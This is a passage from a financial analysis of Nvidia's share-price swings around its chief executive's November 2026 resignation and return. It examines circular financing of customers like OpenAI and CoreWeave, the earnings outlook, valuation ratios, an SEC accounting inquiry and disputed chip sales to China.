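The split between rivals and partners had disappeared by November 20. Nvidia fell 14%, and AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10%. If investors had been worried only about Nvidia, AMD should have gained again, as it did on November 12. Corning, which makes optical products, and the energy company Bloom Energy also fell. The main share indexes of Japan and South Korea each fell more than 5% overnight. Consumer staples, the S&P 500 sector furthest from the AI boom, rose 0.68%. This pattern fits a shared cause much better than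 one confined to Nvidia.

On November 23 the split partly returned. AMD rose 6.85%, less than the technology sector's 9.03%, while CoreWeave gained 22%. Huang's return probably helped AMD's shares by improving the mood about AI in general, but hurt them by making Nvidia a stronger competitor. The better mood and a stronger Nvidia were both good for CoreWeave. CoreWeave closed that day about 8% above its November 19 price and Nvidia 13% above, so both more than recovered their November 20 losses. AMD was still at least about 4% below its November 19 price.

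Intel and Oracle fit the pattern less well. Intel rose 16.34% even though it competes with Nvidia in some products, so Nvidia's gains did not simply come at its rivals' expense. Oracle's 12.34% rise had a separate cause. The company announced that it had all the funding it needed to supply OpenAI with computing power, according to AP's *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026).

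### Several causes on the same day

An event study cannot divide a day's return among the pieces of news that arrived that day. On November 10, when Nvidia fell 5.47%, investors were weighing the board's investigation of Huang, the inflation figures, and a report that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware had reached Chinese companies through a network linked to Alice Huang. Inflation affects the whole market, so the formula removes at least some of its effect. The other two are specific to Nvidia, so the abnormal return combines their effects, although only the investigation concerns whether Huang would keep his job.

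The abnormal return of −7.9% on November 20 has the same problem. It includes the effects of both the news of the SEC's accounting inquiry and any remaining worry about who would run the company, so it does not isolate the effect of Huang's absence.

Prices from within the day can help separate the effect of news from other movement if the news came at a known time. Before the market opened on November 23 and the news about Huang came out, futures (contracts on an index's future level) already pointed to a rise in US shares. AP wrote that his return then "kicked the rally into overdrive". Some of the 3.3% rise in the rest of the index therefore had nothing to do with him, though AP did not report the size of the rise that futures had implied.

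A harder problem is that the formula assumes the market would have moved the same way without Huang's exit or return. If his exit frightened investors away from AI shares in general, it caused part of the index's fall, and the formula wrongly subtracts that part. Taking Nvidia out of the index corrects the arithmetic but not this error. If Huang's return caused the entire rise of the other companies on November 23, nothing should be subtracted, and the effect on Nvidia was the full 31.5%, not 24.9%.

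The timing gives some support to the idea that Huang's exit set off the wider sell-off. Troise and Veiga reported that by November 20 the S&P 500 had fallen for seven sessions in a row, its longest losing run since 2020. Those were the seven sessions without Huang, and the run ended on the day he came back. But the index lost less than half a percent on each of the first two days, when investors had just learned of his resignation and AMD was gaining from it. If his exit did set off the sell-off, it did so with a delay, and by then investors were also worried about the Anthropic debut and a nearly certain rate rise.

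Caterpillar is a useful test because it sells construction equipment and generators for data centers, regardless of whose chips they use. Its shares lost more than 10% in the week of the elections. On November 9, when Nvidia fell over the investigation of Huang, Caterpillar rose 7.2%, so investors did not yet see the investigation as a threat to data center construction. Caterpillar fell 15% in the week of November 16 to 20, then rose 7.2% again on the day Huang returned. By then, investors either had begun to connect him with data center construction as a whole or were buying back all the stocks they had sold the week before.

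The rest of that week favors the second explanation. Nvidia's shares fell about 9% from Monday's close to Friday's, while the weekly gain for the other companies in the S&P 500 grew from 3.3% to about 4.8%.

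## Circular financing between Nvidia and its customers

Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud that buys Nvidia's chips, fell when Huang resigned and jumped when he returned. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to rent computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees the debts of customers who then buy its products.

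Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 26, 2026, equal to 24% of its sales in that period. By October 25 it had also guaranteed up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations. These sums are big enough to affect how many chips Nvidia sells. But its published figures do not support the claim that most of its chips went to customers it was subsidizing, which is the strongest version of the criticism.

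### Four ways to finance a customer

When a supplier buys shares in a customer, the customer never has to repay the money, and the supplier gains if the shares rise. If the customer goes bankrupt, the shares are usually worthless, because a bankrupt company pays its lenders first.

A supplier can also lend money to a customer, which must repay it with interest. This protects the supplier better than owning shares would, but the supplier gains nothing extra if the customer does very well.

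When a supplier guarantees a customer's contract with a bank or landlord, it pays nothing at first but promises to pay if the customer does not. This helps customers with weak credit. In July 2026 the news site Semafor described how a guarantee would work for OpenAI, which has no investment-grade rating (a rating agency's judgment that a borrower is unlikely to default). Nvidia was "essentially lending its own" rating, according to the passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI and Bubbles All the Way Down*.

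In the last form, the chip supplier promises to rent back any computing capacity that a neocloud can't rent to other customers. A neocloud that borrows to build a data center has to convince its lenders that someone will rent the computers. With the supplier's promise, the lenders can count on the neocloud having a minimum income.

Circular financing differs from ordinary supplier credit, in which most companies that sell to other businesses give them some time to pay. Nvidia (2026) reported in its accounts for the quarter to July 26 that customers generally pay shortly after delivery, and that some with investment-grade ratings get between 90 days and a year for large data center projects. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at that date, about 60 days of sales. Such credit is fairly short, covers a particular delivery and goes to companies that could borrow elsewhere, while circular financing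 lasts for years and often goes to customers who could not otherwise buy as much.

It also differs from round-tripping. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, gives the example of two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising on each other's websites. Both report higher revenue and neither makes any profit, but investors who look only at revenue may think both are growing. This is illegal because the companies colluded in secret. Nvidia announced its main deals publicly, and its customers receive chips they can use to earn money from others. But Smith points out that something similar can happen legally and by accident, so disclosure alone does not show whether the sales would have happened without the financing.

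### An invented example

Suppose a chip supplier buys $10 billion of new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all the money on the supplier's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier's gross profit (sales minus production costs) is 75% of sales, close to Nvidia's 74.8%. The example leaves out taxes and other running costs.

The supplier reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, just as it would if the customer had paid with its own money. But it ends up with $10 billion of shares and $2.5 billion less cash, because the $10 billion it paid for the shares came back as payment for the chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make.

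| Supplier's position, in billions of dollars | Sales | Gross profit | Change in cash | Value of shares | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale for cash | 10 | 7.5 | +7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Financed sale, at once | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 10 | +7.5 |
| Financed sale, customer thrives and its shares double | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 20 | +17.5 |
| Financed sale, customer fails | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

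If the supplier invests *I*, sells chips for *S* that cost *C* to make, and ends up with shares worth *V*, its overall gain is

*G* = (*S* − *C*) + (*V* − *I*)

When the customer spends the whole investment on chips, *S* equals *I* and the gain is *V* − *C*. The supplier breaks even if the shares are eventually worth $2.5 billion, a quarter of what it paid. A company with Nvidia's margins can therefore afford many failed investments of this kind.

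This assumes that the supplier could not have sold the same chips to another buyer. If chips are scarce and another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash, the customer's failure leaves the supplier $10 billion worse off than that sale would have, because the supplier has also given up $7.5 billion of profit.

The timing can mislead investors too. The supplier reports the sale when it delivers the chips. It may write off its shares in the customer years later, but it records that as an investment loss and leaves the earlier sales figure unchanged. Meanwhile, investors may assume the profit will recur. If they value the supplier at 20 times its annual profit, an extra $7.5 billion a year adds $150 billion to its market capitalization, even though the supplier itself funded the first year's purchase.

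The customer could instead borrow the $10 billion from a bank, with the supplier guaranteeing the loan. The supplier would immediately report the same sales, gross profit and cash as from an ordinary sale. If the customer thrives, it repays the bank, and the supplier keeps its $7.5 billion gross profit but has no shares that could rise in value. If the customer fails and the bank recovers nothing, the supplier pays the bank $10 billion and ends up with the same $2.5 billion loss as before. Before any default, the supplier's main financial statements show little sign of the risk, and investors have to look for it in the notes.

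### OpenAI, CoreWeave and other customers

| Customer | Form | Amount | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shares | Up to $100 billion planned, $30 billion agreed | September 2025, February 2026 | Smaller investment took the place of the original plan |
| OpenAI's campus in Ohio | Guarantee | Up to $105 billion | August 2026 | Signed, no payments by October 25 |
| CoreWeave | Promise to rent unsold capacity | $6.3 billion | September 2025 | Runs until April 2032 |
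| Other partners | Guarantees, mainly of leases | About $13 billion | As of October 25, 2026 | No payments by that date |

The best-known deal is the one Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion, and OpenAI committed to filling new data centers with millions of Nvidia's chips. The companies never completed the plan in that form. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. That is most of the nearly $50 billion that it has committed to AI labs, a total given by Lange (2026), in *Jenny Harrington Says Jensen Huang 'Incinerated Over $1 Trillion.'*

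The largest guarantee also concerns OpenAI. SB Energy, a developer backed by Japan's SoftBank, is building a data center campus called PORTS-Pike for OpenAI to use on the site of a former plant in Piketon, Ohio. Nvidia's guarantee could have reached $250 billion as first proposed. Nvidia had reduced it to less than $120 billion by August, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, and the signed version is capped at $105 billion. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

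Sources differ on what Nvidia guaranteed. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the guarantee covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings* describes it as 20-year credit support for the leases, with Nvidia's exposure falling as lease payments come in. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia has promised the owner a minimum value for the property, since each rent payment would leave less of the owner's cost to recover. The guarantee still exposes Nvidia to OpenAI's fortunes, because Nvidia would have to make up the shortfall if OpenAI left early and nobody else wanted the buildings.

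According to *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the guarantee ends if the company on the other side of the deal obtains a credit rating. This limits how long Nvidia is exposed if the company does well. But the guarantee will last longest if the company stays too weak to earn a rating, which is also when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave combine several forms of circular financing. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell to other customers through April 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026, it bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. OpenAI is also a large CoreWeave customer, with contracts worth up to $22.4 billion according to the Bloomberg article that Smith quotes. OpenAI can therefore use some of Nvidia's investment to rent capacity from CoreWeave, which can then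 spend that money on Nvidia's chips, though each of these steps is ordinary on its own.

Nvidia's other guarantees are smaller but growing quickly. At the end of July they came to $3.5 billion, for data center leases signed by neoclouds, which had put $712 million in escrow to cover part of the risk. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported that Nvidia's total guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in the following quarter. The cap on the Ohio guarantee was still $105 billion, so the others must have nearly quadrupled, to about $13 billion.

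Nvidia has also put $3.3 billion into companies that finance AI infrastructure. These companies can fund Nvidia's customers even if they aren't customers themselves, which makes it harder to trace how much of Nvidia's money returns as sales.

### How large the deals are compared with sales

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the half-year to July 26, equal to about 24% of its $177.8 billion in sales. It also sold $7.2 billion of shares, so its net spending was about 20% of sales. A year earlier it had spent $1.2 billion, or 1.4% of sales.

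These percentages include shares that Nvidia buys for other reasons, such as its stake in its competitor Intel, so in that respect they overstate the money going to customers. The cash flow statement does not break down the total by company. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that the Intel and SpaceX holdings had swung in value by $20 billion. SpaceX is a more likely case of circular financing because it owns the AI developer xAI, in which Nvidia had planned to invest up to $2 billion in a funding round linked to Nvidia's chips.

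But $1 of investment can also lead to more than $1 of sales. Lenders are more willing to lend to a company if its shareholders will bear the first losses. If a neocloud receives $1 billion from Nvidia and can borrow another $3 billion because of it, it can buy $4 billion of chips. The share of sales that depended on Nvidia's money could therefore be higher or lower than 24%.

At the end of July, Nvidia's shareholdings were valued at about $99 billion in its accounts, almost a third of its total assets. Gains on them came to $23.7 billion in six months, a sixth of its pre-tax profit, and most were on shares it still held. Investors can avoid part of this distortion by using Nvidia's adjusted profit, which excludes such gains. For the quarter to July, adjusted profit was $54.0 billion, compared with reported profit of $59.7 billion. Both figures still include in full Nvidia's chip sales to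 companies it holds shares in.

Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the same half-year. It spent $42.4 billion in cash on other companies' shares, $39.0 billion on buying back its own, and $6.3 billion on dividends. Together these came to $13 billion more than its operations brought in. Nvidia also raised $24.9 billion by selling bonds, officially for general corporate purposes. It could easily have avoided the bond sale by buying back fewer shares, so the sale is not a sign of distress. But its investments had become large enough to compete with payments to shareholders for cash.

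Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under the guarantees, though most or all of that may never fall due. The maximum equals about 40% of Nvidia's sales in the nine months to October 25, and slightly more than its sales in the last three of those months. This comparison leaves out the share purchases because Nvidia has already spent that money. Nvidia had made no payments under the guarantees by October 25, and they take effect gradually as builders complete the projects, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

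The Information's tally of up to $164.5 billion is higher because it includes other commitments for new data centers. Nvidia's July accounts also listed a conditional commitment to buy another $25 billion of shares in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. The company had committed $29 billion to renting cloud computing for its own research, and at least $27 billion more to what it calls AI cloud agreements, which help selected customers obtain data center capacity.

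### Whether most chips went to subsidized buyers

In *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News*, published four days after Huang's resignation, Baker (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion from an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. Baker, an economist and longtime critic of high share prices, wrote that "the bulk of Nvidia's chips" appeared to have gone to companies that Nvidia subsidized through share purchases, loans or loan guarantees. He argued that these subsidies had greatly increased Nvidia's sales. He said they also made the disputed sales to China more important for profits, since Chinese buyers presumably paid the full price themselves.

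In the quarter to October 25, hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from all other data center customers.

The 44% includes neoclouds as well as industrial companies and other businesses that buy chips for their own use. Even if Nvidia had financed all of them, they would have bought less than half of its data center products. Kress estimated that the leading AI labs would contribute about 15% of data center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reported. If "subsidized" means that Nvidia financed the chips' buyer, Baker's claim is probably wrong.

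The claim is harder to reject if the definition is widened to include chips that hyperscalers buy to rent to AI labs Nvidia has financed. Oracle, for instance, agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion worth of data center capacity and is spending billions on Nvidia's chips for it. Oracle is a large company with its own credit, but OpenAI may pay part of the rent with money it got from Nvidia. Nvidia does not publish enough detail to show how many of the hyperscalers' purchases fit this wider definition.

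The criticism has become stronger as Nvidia has come to rely more on customers other than hyperscalers. Sales to these customers rose 195% in a year, while total data center sales rose 110%, so their share must have been only about 31% a year earlier. If it keeps rising at that rate, hyperscalers will soon account for less than half of data center sales, and any weakness in the neoclouds' finances will affect Nvidia's results more.

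### The telecom equipment makers around 2000

Critics often compare these deals with lending during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies were borrowing to build networks across the United States, and equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent them some of the money. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to office buildings. Lucent could report the equipment as sold before Winstar had earned enough to repay the loans.

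Winstar, a customer that had borrowed from Lucent, went bankrupt in April 2001, as did many other companies. Lucent lost money on its loans and lost the borrowers as customers, while equipment from bankrupt companies came onto the market at low prices. A court later ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had paid it shortly before the bankruptcy, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2009. The judges found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment before it needed any, often near the end of a quarter.

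The Winstar case shows that a supplier's financing can change how much a customer orders, as well as who pays for it. No comparable finding exists against Nvidia. OpenAI's promise to use only Nvidia's equipment in Ohio shows that financing can influence whether a customer chooses Nvidia or AMD, but it doesn't show that financing leads customers to buy chips nobody needs.

Nvidia is also in a stronger position than Lucent was. It keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit, much more than telecom equipment makers did, so a failed customer costs it less cash for each dollar of financed sales. Nvidia finances customers mainly by buying their shares and providing guarantees, while Lucent relied on loans. This protects Nvidia less than it may seem to, because a shareholder has a weaker claim than a lender when a customer fails, and a guarantee can cost as much as a loan.

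The telecom companies had also laid far more optical fiber than anyone used, and much of it sat idle for years. But the fiber remained useful for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear. If demand for their services stays as strong as Huang described it in October, the neoclouds can repay their lenders and Nvidia will owe nothing. A neocloud that has to wait for demand to recover will have less valuable computing capacity to sell by then.

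### Nvidia's defense and the risk of everything failing together

Nvidia used to answer its critics by pointing to how little it invested. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it said its investments in private companies equaled about 3% of its sales for the fiscal year so far, and that those companies earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. The argument about the size of its investments was reasonable then, but it no longer holds, because Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies equaled 24% of its sales in the first half of the following fiscal year.

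The second argument, that demand is real, still has merit. A sale to a company Nvidia has invested in is not artificial if people then pay to use the chips. The hyperscalers' purchases of $60.1 billion in a quarter support this argument, because those companies have large profits and do not need Nvidia's money. It is uncertain whether income from AI will eventually cover all this spending, but that would be true even if Nvidia had never invested in a customer.

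The third argument is that Nvidia can afford to pay out on its guarantees. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October 25. At that rate, it would earn enough to cover all $118 billion of its guarantees in less than six months. Any payments would probably also be spread over years, since the Ohio guarantee lasts two decades.

That calculation uses profits from a boom to cover losses that would come in a slump. Nvidia has to pay on the guarantees if data center companies cannot, most likely because demand for AI computing is weak. Nvidia would then also be selling fewer chips, and its shares in OpenAI, CoreWeave and others would be losing value. It would still have commitments to its own suppliers, which had reached $390 billion by October 25, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but the total is more than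 three times its guarantees.

Smith identified two dangers of circular deals in 2025. They make revenue look higher, and they tie the companies' fortunes together, so that trouble at one spreads to the rest. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, made the second point about the original $250 billion proposal. Semafor had compared it to parents cosigning the lease on a child's first apartment. Marshall thought it was more like a company asking a highly paid employee, whose salary it pays, to cosign its lease. His comparison exaggerates Nvidia's dependence on OpenAI, since all the leading labs together account for about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue. But Marshall is right that trouble at OpenAI would also reduce Nvidia's income, whereas parents usually keep their income when their child loses a job.

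Other suppliers do this too. According to the same Semafor article, Broadcom had given Anthropic similar support a few weeks earlier. In October 2025, AMD agreed to a different kind of deal, which could make OpenAI one of its largest shareholders as OpenAI installed tens of billions of dollars' worth of AMD chips. Competition makes it harder for any one supplier to stop, because if Nvidia refused to support a customer, AMD or Broadcom might win the order by offering to.

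### What a new chief executive could have changed

Nvidia's guarantees are contracts that bind the company regardless of who runs it, so Huang's resignation did not release it from its promises in Ohio or to CoreWeave. The resignation also had little effect on Nvidia's ability to pay, since the company was still earning more than $20 billion a month. The risk for neoclouds and AI labs was that a different chief executive would make fewer new deals just as they needed more money to keep building.

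Kress was a plausible person to do that. Technopolis News reported that she had resisted some of Huang's increasingly ambitious deals before he left, and had cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. If so, Nvidia had already become more careful under Huang, but its smaller guarantees grew by $9.5 billion in his last full quarter before he resigned.

On November 17, Kress, as interim chief executive, told analysts that the Ohio guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. The company had not previously disclosed this condition. Kress called it a clarification of existing terms, not a change of policy. She said Nvidia would keep helping customers with financing but was "taking a very strong look" at which companies to help.

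Being more selective makes Nvidia less likely to lose money on weak customers, which is good for its shares. But it also means that some customers will buy fewer chips, and neoclouds could find it harder to borrow from other lenders. Baker had predicted the day before that a successor would examine the financing much more closely and that sales would fall as a result. He thought this expectation had already hurt Nvidia's share price. It may have, but prices alone don't show how much of the decline came from it rather than from worries about the investigations or the search for a new chief executive.

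Huang also mattered because he had defended the deals. Jenny Harrington, an investor and regular CNBC guest, said on November 16 that he had "incinerated all of his credibility". Lange reported that her main concern was circular financing, because investors had accepted Huang's defense of it largely on his word. If she was right, his departure made the deals look riskier even though their terms had not changed. His return would then repair only part of the damage, because investors now had reasons to trust his word less.

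The most pessimistic forecasts assumed that Huang had gone for good. On November 17, Ed Zitron, whose newsletter is highly critical of the AI industry, wrote in *The NVIDIA Bubble* that Huang "is not coming back" and guessed that the board's investigation had already turned up signs of wrongdoing (Zitron, 2026). The board reinstated Huang six days later. His absence was too short to test whether the circular financing would have shrunk without him, because the deals take months to negotiate and years to carry out.

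Neither of the two reasons Nvidia gave for reinstating Huang concerned customer financing. Kress, who had reportedly cut the largest guarantee, stayed on as chief financial officer and so could review the next one. Some decisions had to be made soon, because $18 billion of the $25 billion in further share purchases that Nvidia had promised by July was due before its fiscal year ends in January 2027.

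## Why record earnings did not stop the fall

Nvidia reported record quarterly sales and profit on November 17, and its shares fell on each of the next three trading days. The results covered the three months that ended on October 25, more than two weeks before Huang resigned, so they could not show whether Nvidia had lost any orders because he left. An accounting inquiry and a dispute over how many of Nvidia's chips end up in China also gave some investors reason to doubt the figures.

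### The results and the outlook

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and 20% more than in the previous quarter. Data centers accounted for 93% of revenue. Net income was $65.3 billion, up 105% from a year earlier but only 9% from the previous quarter. Operating income, which excludes gains on shares in other companies, rose 22% in the quarter, so the chip business itself had not slowed.

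Nvidia also raised its forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year that begins in February 2027 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Its earlier forecast was about 70%. If Nvidia meets its forecast for the last quarter, revenue for the current fiscal year would be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would raise that to about $740 billion the following year.

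The forecast for that last quarter was less impressive than it looked. Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, but over 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. It also expected a lower gross margin. The table compares the two quarters, using secwatch.observer's summary of the outlook and the midpoint of each range.

| Billions of dollars, except margin | Quarter to October 25 | Forecast for the next quarter |
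|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 130.0 |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| Operating expenses | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Operating income | 77.5 | about 82 |
| Revenue per week | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Operating income per week | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Under the forecast, weekly revenue would rise 4% and weekly operating income would fall slightly. Even at the top of both ranges, weekly operating income would reach only $6.1 billion. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies often set forecasts they expect to beat, and a new generation of chips, such as the Vera Rubin chips Nvidia had just begun shipping, can cost more to make at first. But the forecast left most of the promised growth to the following year, when weekly revenue would have to average about 50% more than in the forecast quarter, and on November 17 nobody knew who would be running Nvidia by then.

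### The next three sessions

Nvidia published the results after the market closed on Tuesday. Its shares fell in all three remaining sessions that week, and MarketWatch counted seven straight losing sessions up to Friday, November 20. The shares had closed at $156.37 on Monday, according to Lange, and fell again on Tuesday before the results came out. They closed at $125.53 on Friday, so they lost between 14% and 20% in the three sessions after the results.

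Most of the fall came on Friday. The shares closed at about $146 on Thursday, so they had lost less than 7% over Wednesday and Thursday combined. That was a poor response to record profits, but a small drop by that month's standards.

By late Friday morning the shares were down only 3.7% on the day, according to Bloomberg data cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). That afternoon Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting, and the shares closed down 14%. The accounting news probably caused much of the decline, but it cannot explain all of it, because other AI shares were also falling heavily that day and some of Nvidia's further drop may have come before the report.

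### The forward price-earnings ratio

The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. On November 20 it was about 8.4 for Nvidia and 29 for AMD. Both figures come from CNBC, as relayed by 金融界's *英伟达创金融危机来最长连跌* (2026). Turning the calculation around gives the profit that analysts expected:

$125.53 / 8.4 = $14.94 per share

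Analysts expected Nvidia to earn about $360 billion in a year, or roughly $15 for each of its 24.1 billion shares. That was almost 40% more than the $10.80 per share it would earn in a year at the rate of the quarter to October 25, when it earned $2.70 per share.

Ten days earlier, Nvidia's forward ratio was 15, a five-year low against an average of 36, according to *A Short Seller Says China Drove “Over 20%” of Nvidia’s Compute Sales* (Estrada, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 8.4. At the November 10 closing price of about $169, a ratio of 15 implies expected profit of about $11.25 per share. Analysts are unlikely to have raised their forecasts by a third in ten days, so the two ratios probably use different forecasts.

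Nvidia's own outlook supports the higher earnings forecast. If the company reached $740 billion of revenue and kept half of it as profit, compared with 56% in the latest quarter, it would earn about $15 per share. The comparison is rough because the analysts' forecasts cover the next twelve months, which begin before Nvidia's next fiscal year. But even with the lower forecast of $11.25, the price-to-earnings ratio on November 20 would have been about 11, far below AMD's 29.

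Expected near-term growth does not explain the gap with AMD either. AMD's management expected revenue to grow more than 80% the following year, about as fast as Nvidia's.

### What so low a ratio can mean

A simple valuation formula helps to separate the possible reasons. Suppose a company pays all its profit to shareholders, and that profit grows at a constant rate after the first year. Then

*P* / *E* = 1 / (*r* − *g*)

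where *P* is the share price, *E* is next year's profit per share, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand, and *g* is the growth rate. A ratio of 8.4 means that *r* − *g* is 11.9%. Investors who want a 10% return would be paying a fair price if they expected Nvidia's profit to shrink about 2% a year forever after next year. The same investors would need to expect growth of about 6.6% a year to pay 29 times AMD's profit. No real company grows at a constant rate, but the formula shows what has to change for the ratio to be low.

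Investors may think *E* is too high. If they still thought 15 was the right ratio for Nvidia, a price of $125.53 would mean they expected a profit of about $8.40 per share, less than the company was already earning. Cuts in analysts' forecasts, canceled orders or a restatement of past accounts would support this explanation. Nvidia's raised outlook is evidence against it. However, analysts tend to be slow to revise forecasts after bad news, so a low ratio can mean that the forecasts are out of date.

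Investors may instead believe next year's forecast but expect profits to peak soon afterward, which lowers *g*. Flat hyperscaler spending plans for 2028 or falling rental prices for AI chips would be good evidence of this. AMD's ratio is evidence against a peak for the whole industry, since AMD sells into the same boom. It fits better with a fear that Nvidia in particular would lose customers or have to accept smaller margins to keep them.

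A higher *r* means that investors accept the forecasts but want more reward for the risk of being wrong. With long-run growth of 2%, a ratio of 8.4 implies a demanded return of about 14% a year. In that case the ratio should recover when an uncertainty disappears, even if nobody changes a forecast. The ratio did rise on November 23, when the shares closed at 11 times the same $14.94, although Huang's return gave investors no new information about orders already placed. But his return could also have raised their hopes for profits several years away, so the rise could reflect a lower *r*, a higher *g* or both.

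Finally, the price can drop below what most investors think the shares are worth when some holders need or want to sell quickly. The best sign of this would be a fast rebound without any news. Nvidia's rebound coincided with major news, and most of the gain did not last. At the close on December 4, two weeks after the worst of the selling, the shares were at 9.3 times the same forecast. Hurried sales may have deepened the fall on November 20, but they poorly explain why the ratio stayed so low.

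### The accounting inquiry

All of these explanations take Nvidia's reported profits as correct, but the Reuters report of November 20 raised the possibility that they were not. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia, but had not been able to establish the focus. Reuters, citing "two people briefed on the matter" (quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC*, 2026), added that accounting was part of the investigation. It did not say which transactions or years were involved, as Tangermann (2026) pointed out in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*.

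The New York Times then reported that the inquiry was at an early stage. It could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The same article says that a 2025 change in how Nvidia breaks down its sales by country has drawn attention. The company switched from customers' billing addresses to the location of their headquarters, which removed Singapore, where Nvidia does a lot of business, from the breakdown. Nobody has established that the SEC is looking at this change.

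Moving a sale from Singapore to another country in a table would matter less for the share price than an error in the profits, because total revenue would stay the same. It could still be serious if it hid a risk from shareholders, such as a dependence on buyers who might lose access to the chips. An inquiry into when Nvidia recorded its sales would threaten the profit forecasts much more directly. Customer financing can also make sales look stronger than demand alone would, even without an accounting error.

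California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separately subpoenaed Nvidia, according to EconoTimes. His office wants to know whether China obtained advanced chips or confidential information, and whether Nvidia misled its investors. On December 2 Nvidia said it would cooperate fully with any US investigation into possible diversion of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia has told US govt it will cooperate as Rubio demands accountability* (2026). That promise did not answer the questions about accounting. A report two days later said Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late. The delay does not show that the November 17 figures are wrong, but shareholders have to wait longer for the detailed notes behind them.

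### The dispute over sales to China

The short seller Culper Research (2026) estimated on May 13 that China drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. Huang had said that Nvidia was "100% out of China" after the United States tightened its export rules in April 2025. Nvidia later reported that shipments of its Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

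Estrada explains why both figures can be true. Nvidia's figure covers one quarter of shipments to China of one older family of chips. Culper Research tried to estimate a full year of Chinese demand for all of Nvidia's computing products, wherever Nvidia first sold them. That includes chips smuggled into China and chips that never have to enter China because Chinese companies rent them in Southeast Asian data centers.

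Nvidia's method of reporting makes such demand hard to see. It often sells chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to data centers. In *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, Maher gives the example of a chip that goes to a server maker in California and then to a Malaysian operator with Chinese financing, which Nvidia counts as an American sale. The location of a customer's headquarters can also mislead, because at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*.

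Culper Research built its case from trade records, company filings in Singapore and Malaysia, and interviews. According to the trade records, Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of equipment between December 2024 and January 2026, most of it from a server maker partly owned by the Chinese state. Culper also drew on a March 2026 US indictment, in which prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips into China.

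These two flows total about $7 billion. Nvidia's data center computing revenue that year was $162.4 billion, and 20% of that is about $32 billion, more than four times as much. The $7 billion also includes parts that Nvidia didn't make, falls partly outside the fiscal year, and depends on the assumption that all of Speedmatrix's imports served Chinese users. Much of the remaining $25 billion depends on people's estimates. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces the main ones. A former Nvidia employee guessed 20% to 40%, and an analyst in mid-2025 thought at least 25% of Nvidia's chips served Chinese demand. The evidence that some chips reached China is therefore much better than the evidence for the 20% figure.

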